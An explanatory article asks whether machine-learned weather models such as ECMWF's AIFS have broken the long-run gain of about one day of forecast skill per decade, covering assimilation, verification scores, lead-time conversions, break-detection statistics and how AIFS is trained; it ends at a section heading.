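# Did machine-learned weather models break the one-day-per-decade trend in forecast skill?

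## How weather forecasts are made and where the one-day-per-decade figure comes from

In numerical weather prediction, a computer starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and steps the equations of atmospheric motion forward, minutes at a time, until it reaches the day being forecast. Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed the idea at the start of the twentieth century, before there were computers to carry it out. A group at Princeton computed the first such forecasts in 1950, for weather that had already happened, and a group in Stockholm produced the first real-time forecasts in 1954. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs one of the leading global systems and has forecast scores going back to 1980.

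For about forty years, these physics-based models gained roughly one day of useful lead time (how far ahead a forecast reaches) per decade. Since 2022, machine-learned models have matched and then beaten them on many measures of forecast skill. Learned models use past weather data to learn how to step from one weather state to the next, with no equations of motion written in. Whether they have broken the trend depends on what the trend measured and how much of the forecasting chain they replace.

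### From observations to a forecast

Forecasts start with observations. ECMWF receives about 800 million a day, of which about 60 million pass quality control and become available to its physics-based system, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues (2026). Most come from around 90 satellite instruments, which record radiation at many wavelengths rather than measuring temperature or humidity directly. Each gas absorbs and emits radiation at its own wavelengths, so these records contain information about the temperature and humidity of the air at different heights. Weather stations, ships, buoys, aircraft and radiosondes (instrument packages on balloons) supply far fewer observations, but these direct measurements account for around 30% of the total impact of observations on forecasts, according to *Evolution of observations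 usage in the ECMWF Operational atmospheric NWP system* by Dahoui, McNally and Kuscu.

Even sixty million observations leave most of the air unmeasured at any given moment, but a global model needs starting values everywhere on its grid. Forecasting centres fill the gaps through data assimilation. *Observations, assimilation and the improvement of global weather prediction* (Simmons, 2003) describes the procedure. The centre runs a short forecast from its previous estimate of the atmosphere, calculates what each instrument would have measured if that forecast were right, and compares the results with the actual measurements. It then corrects the forecast, weighting each difference according to the expected errors in the forecast and the observation. For example, if the short forecast gives 10 °C at some place with a typical error of 1 degree, and an observation there gives 12 °C with a typical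 error of 2 degrees, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error gives 10.4 °C.

The corrected state is the analysis, the best gridded estimate of the atmosphere at one moment. The corrections are small. Simmons found that their mean square is typically a tenth or less of the change the short forecast made over six hours. Most of the information in an analysis therefore comes through the model, which carries older observations forward and spreads them to places without measurements.

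Since November 1997 ECMWF has used a more demanding version, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var). It searches for the state x at the start of a time window, now twelve hours long, from which the model's run through the window best fits every observation at its own time. In symbols, it looks for the x that minimises

J(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ (y − H(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − H(x)).

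Here x_b is the short forecast, y is the list of observations, and B and R describe the expected errors in x_b and y respectively. H runs the model forward to the time of each observation and computes what the instrument should have measured. The first term penalises departures from the short forecast, and the second penalises departures from the observations.

Centres keep changing their systems, so a series of old analyses mixes changes in the weather with changes in method. A reanalysis avoids this by running one fixed system over decades of archived observations. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes the most widely used one. ERA5 uses the version of the IFS that ECMWF ran in 2016 and gives the state of the atmosphere every hour on a 31 km grid, now going back to 1940. Most learned models trained on it (ECMWF, *Reanalysis*, 2026). ECMWF is producing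 a successor, ERA6, with a 14 km grid. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues expect to publish its first years towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

The physics-based model starts from the analysis. Its equations express the conservation of momentum, mass and energy, together with the gas law that relates pressure to density and temperature. No one can solve these equations exactly, so the computer solves them approximately on a grid, in short time steps. In 2015, ECMWF's model divided the atmosphere into two million columns of air and took 1,440 ten-minute steps to produce a ten-day forecast. Much of the weather, such as a thundercloud or the turbulence over a warm field, is smaller than a grid cell. Modellers represent these small processes with parameterisations, which are formulas that estimate their combined effect on the grid-scale wind, temperature and moisture.

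Learned models replace this stage but generally do not yet replace the earlier ones. Dance, of the University of Reading, points out that both the IFS and ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), need a starting analysis from data assimilation.

A single run doesn't show how reliable it is, and small errors in the analysis grow. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001), a memorandum published as a journal article in 2002, estimates that small errors in 500 hPa height, a quantity explained below, double in roughly a day and a half. Halving the error in the starting state therefore extends the forecast's useful range by a day and a half at best, and each further day requires a starting error more than a third smaller than the last, unless the model also improves. Centres deal with the uncertainty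 by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same period that differ slightly in their starting states and in how they treat small-scale physics. If 20 of 50 members predict rain in a town on Thursday, the raw probability of rain is 40%.

The last stage is post-processing. Models have systematic errors, such as predicting temperatures that are too warm in valleys at night, and forecasters can estimate these errors from past forecasts and subtract them. This can improve forecasts considerably. Leutbecher's *Ensemble Prediction* compares forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km up over the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2008/09. After this kind of calibration, ECMWF's ensemble did as well as a combination of the world's four best ensembles, including its own.

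### What forecasters score

The one-day-per-decade figure is based on the height of the 500 hPa surface. Air pressure is about 1,000 hectopascals (hPa) at sea level and falls to 500 hPa near 5.5 km, with about half the mass of the atmosphere below. The warmer the air below it, the higher this surface lies. On the mean winter maps of Simmons and Hollingsworth, the height contours range from 5,280 m in the far north to 5,760 m towards the subtropics. Away from the tropics, the wind at this level blows nearly along the contours, so the map shows the large waves in the westerly flow that steer storms and separate cold spells from mild ones.

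Forecasters score this field partly for that reason and partly out of habit. Simmons gives practical reasons: forecasts of it remain in wide use, it has the most comprehensive records, and it allows "the simplest of messages". The field is also smooth, and hills and coastlines disturb it much less than they do the wind at ten metres. A good score at 500 hPa means that the forecast got the large-scale pattern right, but does not guarantee that it got the rainfall right in a particular valley.

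Three measures recur in the literature. Write f for the forecast value at a grid point, a for the value in the analysis that later serves as the truth, c for the normal value for the time of year, and N for the number of points. (In practice each point also carries a weight for the area it covers.) The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (f − a)² ].

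It comes in metres, and lower is better. The anomaly correlation asks whether the forecast put the departures from normal in the right places:

ACC = Σ (f − c)(a − c) / √[ Σ (f − c)² × Σ (a − c)² ].

It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 is perfect. The World Meteorological Organization's definition also removes any average error over the region. Four invented grid points, with all values in metres, show how the two behave.

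| Point | Normal | Analysis | Forecast | Actual departure | Forecast departure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,300 | 5,360 | 5,340 | +60 | +40 | −20 |
| B | 5,400 | 5,380 | 5,360 | −20 | −40 | −20 |
| C | 5,500 | 5,420 | 5,440 | −80 | −60 | +20 |
| D | 5,600 | 5,640 | 5,660 | +40 | +60 | +20 |

Every error is 20 m in size, so the RMSE is 20 m. The products of the forecast and analysis departures sum to 10,400. The squared departures sum to 10,400 for the forecast and 12,000 for the analysis, so the anomaly correlation is 10,400 / √(10,400 × 12,000), or 0.93.

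Subtracting the normals matters because, with raw heights, the forecast's correlation rises to 0.99, and a forecaster who issued only the normals would get 0.88 simply for knowing that the surface is lower in the north than in the south. ECMWF (2015) warned in an older user guide that seasonal variation causes the same problem. The anomaly correlation can also be high when a forecast has the pattern right but the strength badly wrong. Halving all the forecast departures in the table leaves it at 0.93 but raises the RMSE to 32 m. For this reason, *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* treats the square of the anomaly correlation as a measure of potential skill rather than the skill a user actually gets.

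For an ensemble there is no single f. The continuous ranked probability score compares two curves, the forecast probability P_f(x) that the height will be x or less, and the same curve for the outcome, P_a(x), which jumps from 0 to 1 at the analysed value:

CRPS = ∫ [P_f(x) − P_a(x)]² dx.

A lower score is better. For a single forecast, the score equals the absolute error (Leutbecher, 2016, *Ensemble Verification II*), so the forecast at point A scores 20 m. Suppose instead that an ensemble has two members, at 5,340 and 5,380 m. Between those values P_f is one half, so the squared gap is a quarter over 40 m, and the score is 10 m. Two members at 5,260 and 5,460 m have the same average, which is exactly right, but they score 50 m because they are too far apart.

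### One day per decade

The usual source for the trend is *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, a 2015 review in *Nature* by Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet. It plots the anomaly correlation of ECMWF's 500 hPa height forecasts from 1981 onwards, at three, five, seven and ten days ahead, for the regions outside the tropics in both hemispheres. Skill for forecasts 3 to 10 days ahead had risen by about one day per decade, so a 6-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a 5-day forecast ten years earlier.

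They also gave two thresholds for reading the chart. A correlation above 60% indicates a useful forecast, and one above 80% indicates a high degree of accuracy. Both thresholds are conventions, and the 60% one goes back at least to 1980. ECMWF explains it in its current user guide as the level below which the forecast positions of large weather systems are no longer useful to a forecaster. Single forecasts now typically fall to 60% around day 8 or 9. The ensemble average stays above it until about day 10, because averaging smooths out the smaller features that the members disagree about.

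Simmons and Hollingsworth had earlier found the same rate using a different measure, the RMSE of 500 hPa height and sea-level pressure. They compared ECMWF's forecasts from 2001 with those from 1990. In the northern hemisphere, four-day and five-day forecasts had become about as accurate as three-day and four-day forecasts, respectively, had been a decade before. In the southern hemisphere, the most recent one-day improvement had taken only three years.

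In the early 1980s, a three-day forecast for the southern hemisphere was only a little better than a five-day forecast for the northern hemisphere, because the south is mostly ocean and has few ships and weather stations. Between 1996/97 and 2000/01, the RMSE of one-day forecasts fell from 19.7 to 10.7 m in the south and from 13.4 to 9.1 m in the north, and by 2015 skill in the two hemispheres was almost equal. Much of the south's faster improvement therefore came from catching up with the north, and that gain cannot be repeated.

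Simmons and Hollingsworth also counted failed forecasts, which users may notice more than a change in the average correlation. In ECMWF's first year of daily forecasting, 36% of its five-day forecasts for Europe fell below the 0.6 mark. The figure was 19% in the year to August 1991 and 6% in the year to August 2001.

One day per decade is a long-run average, and the pace has varied. By 2003, forecasts for the northern hemisphere had gained their latest day of skill in six or seven years, according to Simmons. Around 2011 and 2012, the scores seemed to stall. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) compared the operational forecasts with forecasts from ERA-Interim, the reanalysis that preceded ERA5 and used a fixed forecasting system. The correlation of the ERA-Interim forecasts had also dropped, and the operational system's lead over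 them had grown. Most likely, the atmosphere had become harder to predict for a while, and the operational system had kept improving.

### What produced the trend

Many changes together produced the improvement. Simmons lists the ten changes to ECMWF's system between late 1997 and early 2003 that most improved one-day forecasts, along with how much each reduced error in trials before it was introduced. The reductions add up to 5.3 m in the north and 9.9 m in the south. The largest, 1.5 m in the north and 2.3 m in the south, came from a package of changes in October 1999 that included new error statistics for the assimilation, satellite wind data, finer layers near the ground, and better treatment of clouds, convection and mountains. The switch to 4D-Var reduced error by 0.5 m in the north and 1.8 m in the south, and a finer grid in November 2000 reduced it by 0.8 m and 0.7 m. The trial results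 matched the fall in error that followed in daily use, so a run of easily predicted weather cannot explain the improvement in these short-range forecasts. Simmons and Hollingsworth were less sure that this was true of the medium range, from about 3 to 15 days.

A reanalysis can help separate the progress that came from better observations from the progress that came from better use of them, because forecasts from a fixed system can improve only if the observations do (or if the weather becomes easier to predict). Simmons used ERA-40, which applied a system close to ECMWF's of 2001 to observations from 1957 onwards. In the northern hemisphere, this system's forecasts from late-1950s observations were considerably better than ECMWF's actual forecasts in 1980, so better models and assimilation had contributed more there than better observations. By contrast, the same system's forecasts for Australia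 and New Zealand were poor through the 1950s and 1960s and improved dramatically at the end of 1978, when new satellite sounders, winds from geostationary satellites, and many more drifting buoys and aircraft reports became available.

Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, reached a similar conclusion for the thirty years to 2013, using ERA-Interim and a simple model of error growth. Improvements to the forecast model contributed most, better starting states contributed a great deal around 2000, and changes in the available observations contributed less. They note that ERA-Interim begins in the satellite era, so their test could not measure the effect of introducing satellites.

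EUMETSAT, the agency that operates Europe's weather satellites, gives satellites more credit. It says they supply more than 95% of the observations that forecasting systems assimilate, and that their data have helped to cut errors in one-day forecasts by 64%. Other changes over the same period may also have contributed to that reduction.

The contributions are hard to separate because each depends on the others. Early systems took in temperature profiles derived from satellite measurements. Satellites had already been in orbit for years when variational assimilation made it possible to use the raw radiation measurements instead. Dahoui and colleagues credit the combination of that step with 4D-Var for sharply narrowing the gap in forecast skill between the hemispheres. According to Bauer and colleagues, more accurate model physics brings the short forecast closer to the observations, which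 allows the assimilation to use more of them and gives the next forecast a better starting analysis. Finer grids depended on computing power, which was growing about tenfold every five years and allowed ECMWF to reduce the grid spacing of its main model from just under 40 km in 2003 to 16 km in 2015.

The curves in the *Nature* review show the skill of single forecasts, so they do not capture the value of ensembles in indicating how far to trust a forecast. Ensembles did improve single forecasts indirectly, because assimilation uses them to estimate how uncertain the short forecast is on a given day.

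Comparing ERA5 with the older ERA-Interim provides a check on the overall trend. ERA5's system dates from 2016 and ERA-Interim's from 2006. ECMWF has run forecasts from both over the same decades of past weather, which removes differences in the weather from the comparison. Hersbach and colleagues found that the newer system, with ten more years of development, gained up to one day of lead time. Some of that gain came from the data, because ERA5 also assimilated more observations, many of them reprocessed.

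## How skill is converted into days, and what would count as a break

To measure a gain in days, a forecasting centre picks a level of skill, finds the lead time at which its forecasts fall to that level, and tracks that lead time from year to year.

For ECMWF's single forecast, the threshold is an anomaly correlation of 80% for 500 hPa height. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, track the lead time at which the twelve-month average drops below 80%, for Europe and for each hemisphere outside the tropics. If the average correlation is 84% at day 6 and 76% at day 7, it crosses 80% at about day 6.5. If both figures rise by one percentage point the following year, the crossing moves three hours (an eighth of a day) later, slightly more than the 2.4 hours a year that amounts to one day per decade.

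The ensemble has a headline score of its own, which uses the continuous ranked probability skill score:

CRPSS = 1 − CRPS / CRPS_clim.

Here CRPS_clim is the score of a forecast that gives only the usual range of values for the time of year. The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than climate records. ECMWF tracks the lead time at which the skill score for temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, drops below 25%.

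The threshold affects the answer. *ECMWF forecast performance* (Haiden, 2024) plots the ensemble score with thresholds of both 25% and 50%. The score crosses 50% days earlier, at a range where errors behave differently. In comparisons with other centres, ECMWF has used correlation thresholds of 85% and 86%. It used 86% because some centres' forecasts end before their correlation falls to 80%.

The result also depends on whether a centre scores a single forecast or an ensemble average. According to ECMWF, in the year to June 2024 its ensemble average for 500 hPa height was as good at day 9 as a single member at day 7. For 850 hPa temperature, the gap was almost two and a half days. Averaging alone produced these gaps, so a fair comparison sets single forecasts against single forecasts and ensembles against ensembles.

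### From a percentage to days

Studies of learned models usually report a percentage cut in error. Converting that to days also requires knowing how fast error grows with lead time.

Suppose the old system's error grows by a constant fraction g per day, so that at lead time t it is

E_old(t) = E₀ e^(gt).

The new system cuts the error by a fraction r at every lead time:

E_new(t) = (1 − r) E₀ e^(gt).

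The gain is the extra time Δ that the new system can run before its error reaches the old system's error at t. Setting E_new(t + Δ) equal to E_old(t) gives (1 − r) e^(gΔ) = 1, and therefore

Δ = −ln(1 − r) / g.

With r = 5% and g = 0.2 per day, Δ is 0.0513 / 0.2 = 0.26 days, or about six hours. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes a learned model from Google, in effect uses the same conversion when it equates errors roughly 5% below those of the model's predecessor on upper-level variables with about six more hours of lead time. At the old rate of one day per decade, a six-hour gain took two and a half years.

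| Error growth per day (g) | Gain from 5% less error | Gain from 10% less error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12 hours | 25 hours |
| 0.15 | 8 hours | 17 hours |
| 0.20 | 6 hours | 13 hours |
| 0.30 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 0.46 | 3 hours | 5 hours |

The last row corresponds to the doubling time of a day and a half that Simmons and Hollingsworth estimated for small errors. Some estimates are shorter. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports pairs of forecasts run with GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind. The starting states in each pair differed by random noise about a quarter the size of the error in ECMWF's analysis. From day 3 the difference between the two forecasts doubled roughly every day, which makes g about 0.7. At that rate a 5% improvement would be worth less than two hours.

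But these are growth rates for tiny differences between two runs of one model. The error of a real medium-range forecast is already large, and large errors grow more slowly. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) fitted a curve to published experiments with a weather model and found a growth rate of about

g = 0.1 × E^(−0.63) per day,

where E is the error as a fraction of its maximum. At a tenth of the maximum, g is 0.43. At half of the maximum it is 0.15.

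To see where the 80% threshold falls on this curve, it helps to link the correlation to the error. If forecast and analysis depart from normal by the same typical amount A, and the forecast has no average error, then

RMSE = A √[2 (1 − ACC)].

A forecast with no relation to the actual weather has a correlation of zero and an error of 1.41 A. This is the maximum, and ECMWF points out in its older user guide that it is 41% worse than issuing the normals. At a correlation of 80%, the error is 0.63 A, or 45% of the maximum, and the fitted curve gives g = 0.17. So a value near 0.2 is reasonable for the headline score. It also agrees with the invented example above, because raising the correlation from 80% to 81% cuts the error by 2.5%, which is equivalent to three hours at g = 0.2.

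Because g falls as the forecast runs on, the same percentage cut in error gains more time at longer range. If a forecast started from an almost perfect analysis and followed the fitted curve exactly, g would be about 0.32 at day 5 and 0.16 at day 10, so a 5% cut would gain four hours at day 5 and eight at day 10. Near the maximum error, g approaches zero and the formula stops being useful, because it would convert a trivial improvement into days.

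### Why a day of temperature differs from a day of height

The errors in 500 hPa height and in temperature two metres above the ground also have different causes. Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, attributes the height error to loss of predictability, the growth of small errors into large ones. The temperature error includes this growth too, along with systematic errors and representativeness error, which arises because a thermometer measures one spot while the model gives a value for a whole grid cell. The systematic and representativeness errors are present on the first day and hardly grow.

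The squared error can be written as b² + e², where b is the fixed part of the error and e is the part that grows. The total error then grows at the rate of e multiplied by e² / (b² + e²). If the fixed part makes up half of the squared error, a growth rate of 0.2 per day becomes 0.1. The number of days gained from a given cut in total error now depends on which part was reduced. A 5% cut in e lowers the total by only about 2.5%, but dividing by the slower growth rate gives the same six hours as if there were no fixed part. Days are therefore a fairer measure of this improvement than percentages, which the fixed part dilutes. If a centre instead reduces b, for example by correcting a warm bias, and the total falls by 5%, the formula gives twelve hours. Users get a better forecast, but the centre can't predict the weather pattern any further ahead than before.

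Regions differ for the same reason. Haiden (2026), *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, reports that five-day forecasts have an RMSE of 2.74 °C in the US Midwest and 4.74 °C in Siberia, although temperature varies only 20% more in Siberia. In the Midwest, errors in the temperature at 850 hPa account for almost 60% of the error at the ground by day 10. In Siberia, they account for almost none of the ground error at short range, because very cold air near the ground can become decoupled from the air above. More of Siberia's error is therefore local and present early, so a given percentage improvement should convert into more days there.

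For rain, g is in a similar range. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, equates the AIFS's improvement of about 10% over the IFS in medium-range rain forecasts with a gain of half a day to a day, which implies a g between about 0.1 and 0.2. The number of days from this kind of conversion is normally uncertain by a factor of two. Where a centre has published the two systems' skill curves, it is safer to read the days off those.

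### Easy years and the ERA5 control

Some years are easier to forecast than others. A winter dominated by slow, persistent weather patterns raises all forecast scores, and a changeable one lowers them, so the raw curve can rise even if the forecasting system hasn't improved.

A crude way to check whether easier weather explains an improvement is to score a forecast that takes no skill to make. Haiden and colleagues use persistence, which assumes that the weather in six days will be the same as today's. In the year to July 2025, the RMSE of ECMWF's six-day forecasts of 500 hPa height reached a record low in both hemispheres. Persistence also did slightly better than before in the south, so easier weather probably helped there. In the north, the forecasts improved even though persistence did worse.

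A better control is a real forecasting system that nobody upgrades, like the ERA-Interim forecasts that explained the apparent stall of 2011 and 2012. A dip in the skill of both the control and the operational forecasts suggests that the weather was harder to predict. If the gap between them widens, that suggests the operational system has improved. ECMWF used ERA-Interim this way for more than a decade, but by the time Haiden, Janousek and Hersbach wrote *ERA5 aids in forecast performance monitoring*, it had become a poor match for the operational system. Its grid spacing was 80 km, compared with 9 km for the operational forecast, and it couldn't use some of the newer observations. ECMWF now uses forecasts from ERA5 instead.

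Two recent cases show how much the control can change the interpretation of a score. ECMWF's score for single forecasts of rain fell from 2022 onwards, but the score for the ERA5 forecasts fell too, which suggests that ECMWF's system had not got worse. Its score has since recovered, and its lead over ERA5 is close to its highest level. For tropical cyclones, the average error in three-day forecasts of position reached a record low of just under 150 km in the latest season, but the margin over ERA5 had been roughly constant for several years. Haiden and colleagues attribute the record to a combination of an easier season and earlier upgrades.

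The ERA5 forecast is a single run, so using it as the control for ensembles takes an extra step. ECMWF "dresses" it by placing a bell curve around each forecast value, based on the average and spread of its errors over the previous 30 days, and can then calculate a CRPS for both the dressed forecast and the ensemble. The dressed forecast is a fairly hard baseline to beat, because it is a smooth curve while the ensemble has only 50 members.

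The control has two limits. ERA5 takes in new observations as they arrive, so a new satellite may improve both forecasts, and the gap between them would then understate the satellite's benefit. Also, once ERA6 replaces ERA5, ECMWF will have to join two series measured against different baselines.

### Was the physics-based trend still holding?

Whether learned models broke the trend depends partly on whether the trend still held when they arrived. If physics-based forecasts had already stopped improving, the learned models might only have restored the old pace.

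The 2025 evaluation describes the twelve-month average of the 80% measure as "consistently high" in all three regions but finds no clear sign of recent improvement. It attributes this lack of a clear trend to variation within and between years, which hides small gains, and to single forecasts having improved somewhat less than the ensemble.

The ensemble's skill has kept improving. Cycle 48r1, an upgrade of the IFS in June 2023, refined the ensemble's grid to 9 km and brought what ECMWF called a substantial increase in skill. By June 2024 the ensemble headline score was at a new high. According to Haiden and Chevallier, Cycle 49r1, introduced on 12 November 2024, improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent and brought the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee, which represents the member states,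 ranked it a little lower, as the largest since Cycle 46r1 several years earlier. Relative to the ERA5 control, the ensemble's skill at day 5 reached its highest level so far.

Cycle 49r1 began assimilating two-metre temperature readings by day and night, and it moved the parallel analyses that supply the ensemble's starting states to a 9 km grid. It also introduced a scheme that varies uncertain quantities inside the model's parameterisations from one ensemble member to the next, whereas the old scheme varied their combined output. ECMWF tested the package on more than 400 ensemble forecasts. Both the CRPS and the anomaly correlation of the ensemble average improved in 73% of comparisons across variables, heights, regions and lead times, though results in the tropics were more mixed.

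The single forecast benefited less partly because some of the ensemble's gain came from correcting its spread. The old ensemble had spread its members too widely in the storm tracks, and the upgrade reduced that excess by 10%. This correction lowers the CRPS even if the forecasts are no better centred, but it doesn't affect the 80% measure. A twelve-month average to July 2025 may also hide some progress, because it still includes more than three months of the old cycle.

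If "several percent" means 3%, the upgrade was worth about four hours at g = 0.2, or a year and a half of progress at the old trend. That is a large gain for one upgrade, but upgrades of this size do not come every year. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* includes a chart in which the skill of the IFS relative to ERA5 rises from 2009 to 2025 for all four upper-air variables shown. Physics-based forecasting was still improving when learned models went into service. It is less certain that it was still improving by a full day per decade, and on the traditional measure it probably was not.

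The long-term record is another reason for caution about the figure. According to Haiden, ECMWF has cut the error of its five-day forecasts of 850 hPa temperature by 40% since 1985, or about 1.3% a year on average. At g = 0.2, that is a gain of 2.6 days in forty years. A gain of four days would require g to be as low as 0.13. These conversions are rough, because g may not have stayed constant for forty years and some of the temperature error may not grow with lead time. Still, the one-day-per-decade trend was found for the large-scale pattern at 500 hPa, and forecasts of other variables may have improved more slowly. Forecasts of two-metre temperature improved more slowly than those at 850 hPa, by about 25% in thirty years.

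### Tests for a break

Learned models could have changed the trend through a level shift, a one-off jump after which progress continues at the old rate, or a slope change, after which skill rises at a faster rate. A level shift of half a day puts forecasts five years ahead of the old trend, and that lead stays constant. If the slope doubles, the lead is half a day after five years and a full day after ten.

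A level shift is easier to establish, because both systems can forecast the same days. The same weather then affects both, so subtracting one system's errors from the other's cancels most of the noise. ECMWF had more than 1,000 pairs of single forecasts for Cycle 49r1, spread over about two years, but far fewer can be enough. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for version 2 of AIFS Single compares it with version 1.1 on about 180 pairs of forecasts, started twice a day from January to March 2026, and marks the differences that are significant at the 95% level. Three months of forecasts can therefore show whether one system beats another on large-scale scores in that season. A full year is the sensible minimum for a claim about forecasts in general, and two years help to detect small differences.

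To count as a break, a jump in skill must be clearly larger than the gain from an ordinary upgrade, not just statistically significant, because the old trend is itself made up of many small jumps from upgrades. Cycle 49r1 is a good yardstick because it was an unusually large upgrade. The comparison should also use the current IFS, since a learned model that beats the 2019 IFS may have gained only what seven years of normal development would have added.

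A slope change takes longer, and no quantity of forecasts made in one year can reveal it. With one value per year for n years, and random scatter of σ days around the trend, the standard error of the fitted slope is

σ √[12 / (n³ − n)].

The table shows how many years are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a faster slope at the usual 95% confidence level. It assumes that the old rate of one day per decade is known. The two levels of scatter are also assumptions. A scatter of 0.2 days might suit a raw curve, and 0.1 days might suit a curve corrected with the ERA5 control.

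| New rate | Scatter of 0.1 days | Scatter of 0.2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days per decade | 8 years | 12 years |
| 2 days per decade | 5 years | 8 years |
| 3 days per decade | 3 years | 5 years |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that each year is independent and σ is known, and because real upgrades arrive in irregular steps. AIFS Single became operational in February 2025 and the ensemble version that July, so operational scores could confirm a doubled rate around 2030 at the earliest.

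The trend has to be measured from after the switch to machine-learned models, because a one-time jump in skill can look like a faster rate of progress. Suppose skill rises at one day per decade for ten years, except for a jump of half a day after the fifth. A straight line fitted to all ten years has a slope of 1.8 days per decade, although the rate is the same before and after the jump. Fitting a single line from 2015 to 2026 risks this mistake.

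Developers can measure a trend sooner by running successive versions of a learned model on the same past weather, which removes most of the scatter. The comparison of WeatherNext 3 with its predecessor does this, but covers only a little over a year. Estimating the trend requires several such comparisons, preferably from more than one developer and on test years excluded from every model's training data.

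Either kind of break could be confined to the upper air, so both tests need repeating on scores for surface weather. Several of ECMWF's headline scores could be used for this. One is the share of five-day ensemble forecasts with a large temperature error (a CRPS above 5 °C), which has fallen from about 7% to 3% in twenty years. Others measure large wind errors and the lead time at which the skill of rain forecasts falls below a set level. These scores compare forecasts with station readings, so matching a smooth analysis does not in itself improve a model's score.

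Changes in large temperature errors take more data to detect than changes in average errors. Large errors are now rare, about twice as common in winter as in summer, and clustered in cold spells, so bad forecasts at a hundred stations on the same night are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. One year of data is enough to detect a level shift in average temperature or wind errors, but two or three winters would be safer for large errors. A change in slope would take at least as long to confirm as in the upper air, and probably longer, because two-metre temperature forecasts have improved by only about 1% a year, and doubling that rate would add only one percentage point a year.

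## How learned models forecast, and how much of their advantage is smoothing

Learned models replace physics-based models in one stage of forecasting, the run forward from the analysis. Their maps tend to be smoother than those of physics-based models, and a smoother map can score better without containing any more information. Part of the learned models' lead could therefore come from how forecasts are scored rather than from better forecasts.

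### One six-hour step

ECMWF's AIFS is an example of how these models work. *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, which the single-forecast version still broadly follows.

The model takes two analyses as input, one for the starting time and one for six hours earlier, which together show the current weather and how it is changing. Each analysis covers 542,080 grid points about 31 km apart. At every point it gives the heights of 13 pressure surfaces between 1,000 and 50 hPa, and the temperature, humidity and three components of wind on each. It also gives eight quantities at or near the surface, such as two-metre temperature and sea-level pressure. Each analysis therefore contains about 47 million numbers. Other inputs don't need to be forecast, such as terrain height, the time of day and incoming sunlight.

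These numbers pass through a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable constants called weights. The network has three parts.

The encoder transfers information from the fine grid to a coarser one, which has 40,320 points roughly 110 km apart. Each coarse point holds 1,024 numbers. Training determines what these numbers represent, so they have no fixed physical meaning.

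The processor computes how the weather develops. It has 16 layers, each of which updates the numbers at every coarse point using the numbers at the points in a window around it. How much each of those points counts depends on the numbers themselves (a mechanism called attention). One layer can move information only as far as the window reaches, but 16 layers together can move it much further.

The decoder converts the result back to the fine grid, using the three nearest coarse points for each fine point. It predicts the change in the weather over six hours, which the model adds to the starting state. It also predicts the rainfall over those six hours, which the model does not use in the next step.

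The model then uses its own output as the latest state and repeats the calculation. Forty steps give a ten-day forecast and sixty give a fifteen-day one. The IFS needs 1,920 steps of seven and a half minutes to forecast ten days, because its approximate solution of the equations of motion stays accurate and stable only if the steps are short.

Nothing in the early versions of AIFS forced them to obey physical laws, and they sometimes forecast negative rain, or more rain from convection (showers and thunderstorms) than in total. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes a final layer that prevents both errors by setting negative rain to zero and calculating convective rain as a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the total. These limits apply to only a few variables, such as rain and cloud, and the model can still create or lose small amounts of mass.

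### How training sets the weights

At first the weights are arbitrary and the output is useless. During training, the model receives past states from ERA5 and produces a forecast for six hours later, and the training program compares this with what ERA5 shows for that time. The comparison gives a single number, the loss. For AIFS Single it is the average squared error over all grid points, levels and variables:

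L = average of w (f − a)².

Here f is the forecast value, a is the value in the analysis, and w is a weight, chosen by ECMWF, that accounts for the area around each point, balances the variables, and makes errors high in the atmosphere count for less. The training program then calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect L, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. ECMWF repeated this 260,000 times, with 16 examples each time, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022.

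A model that forecasts well at six hours may still forecast poorly at ten days, because after the first step it works from its own imperfect output. To address this, a second phase of training, called rollout, has the model run two steps in a row, then three, and eventually twelve, which covers 72 hours. The loss is calculated over the whole run, so training adjusts the weights to account for errors that build up along the way.

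For AIFS Single 1.1, the second phase of training used ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022 instead of ERA5. This fine-tuning adapts the model to the analyses that start its daily forecasts, which differ slightly from ERA5. Unlike ERA5, they come from the current IFS, and ECMWF interpolates them from a 9 km grid to the coarser grid of AIFS. For version 2, which became operational in May 2026, ECMWF added experimental analyses from an IFS version it was about to introduce, as Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2*.

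### Why squared error produces blurred forecasts

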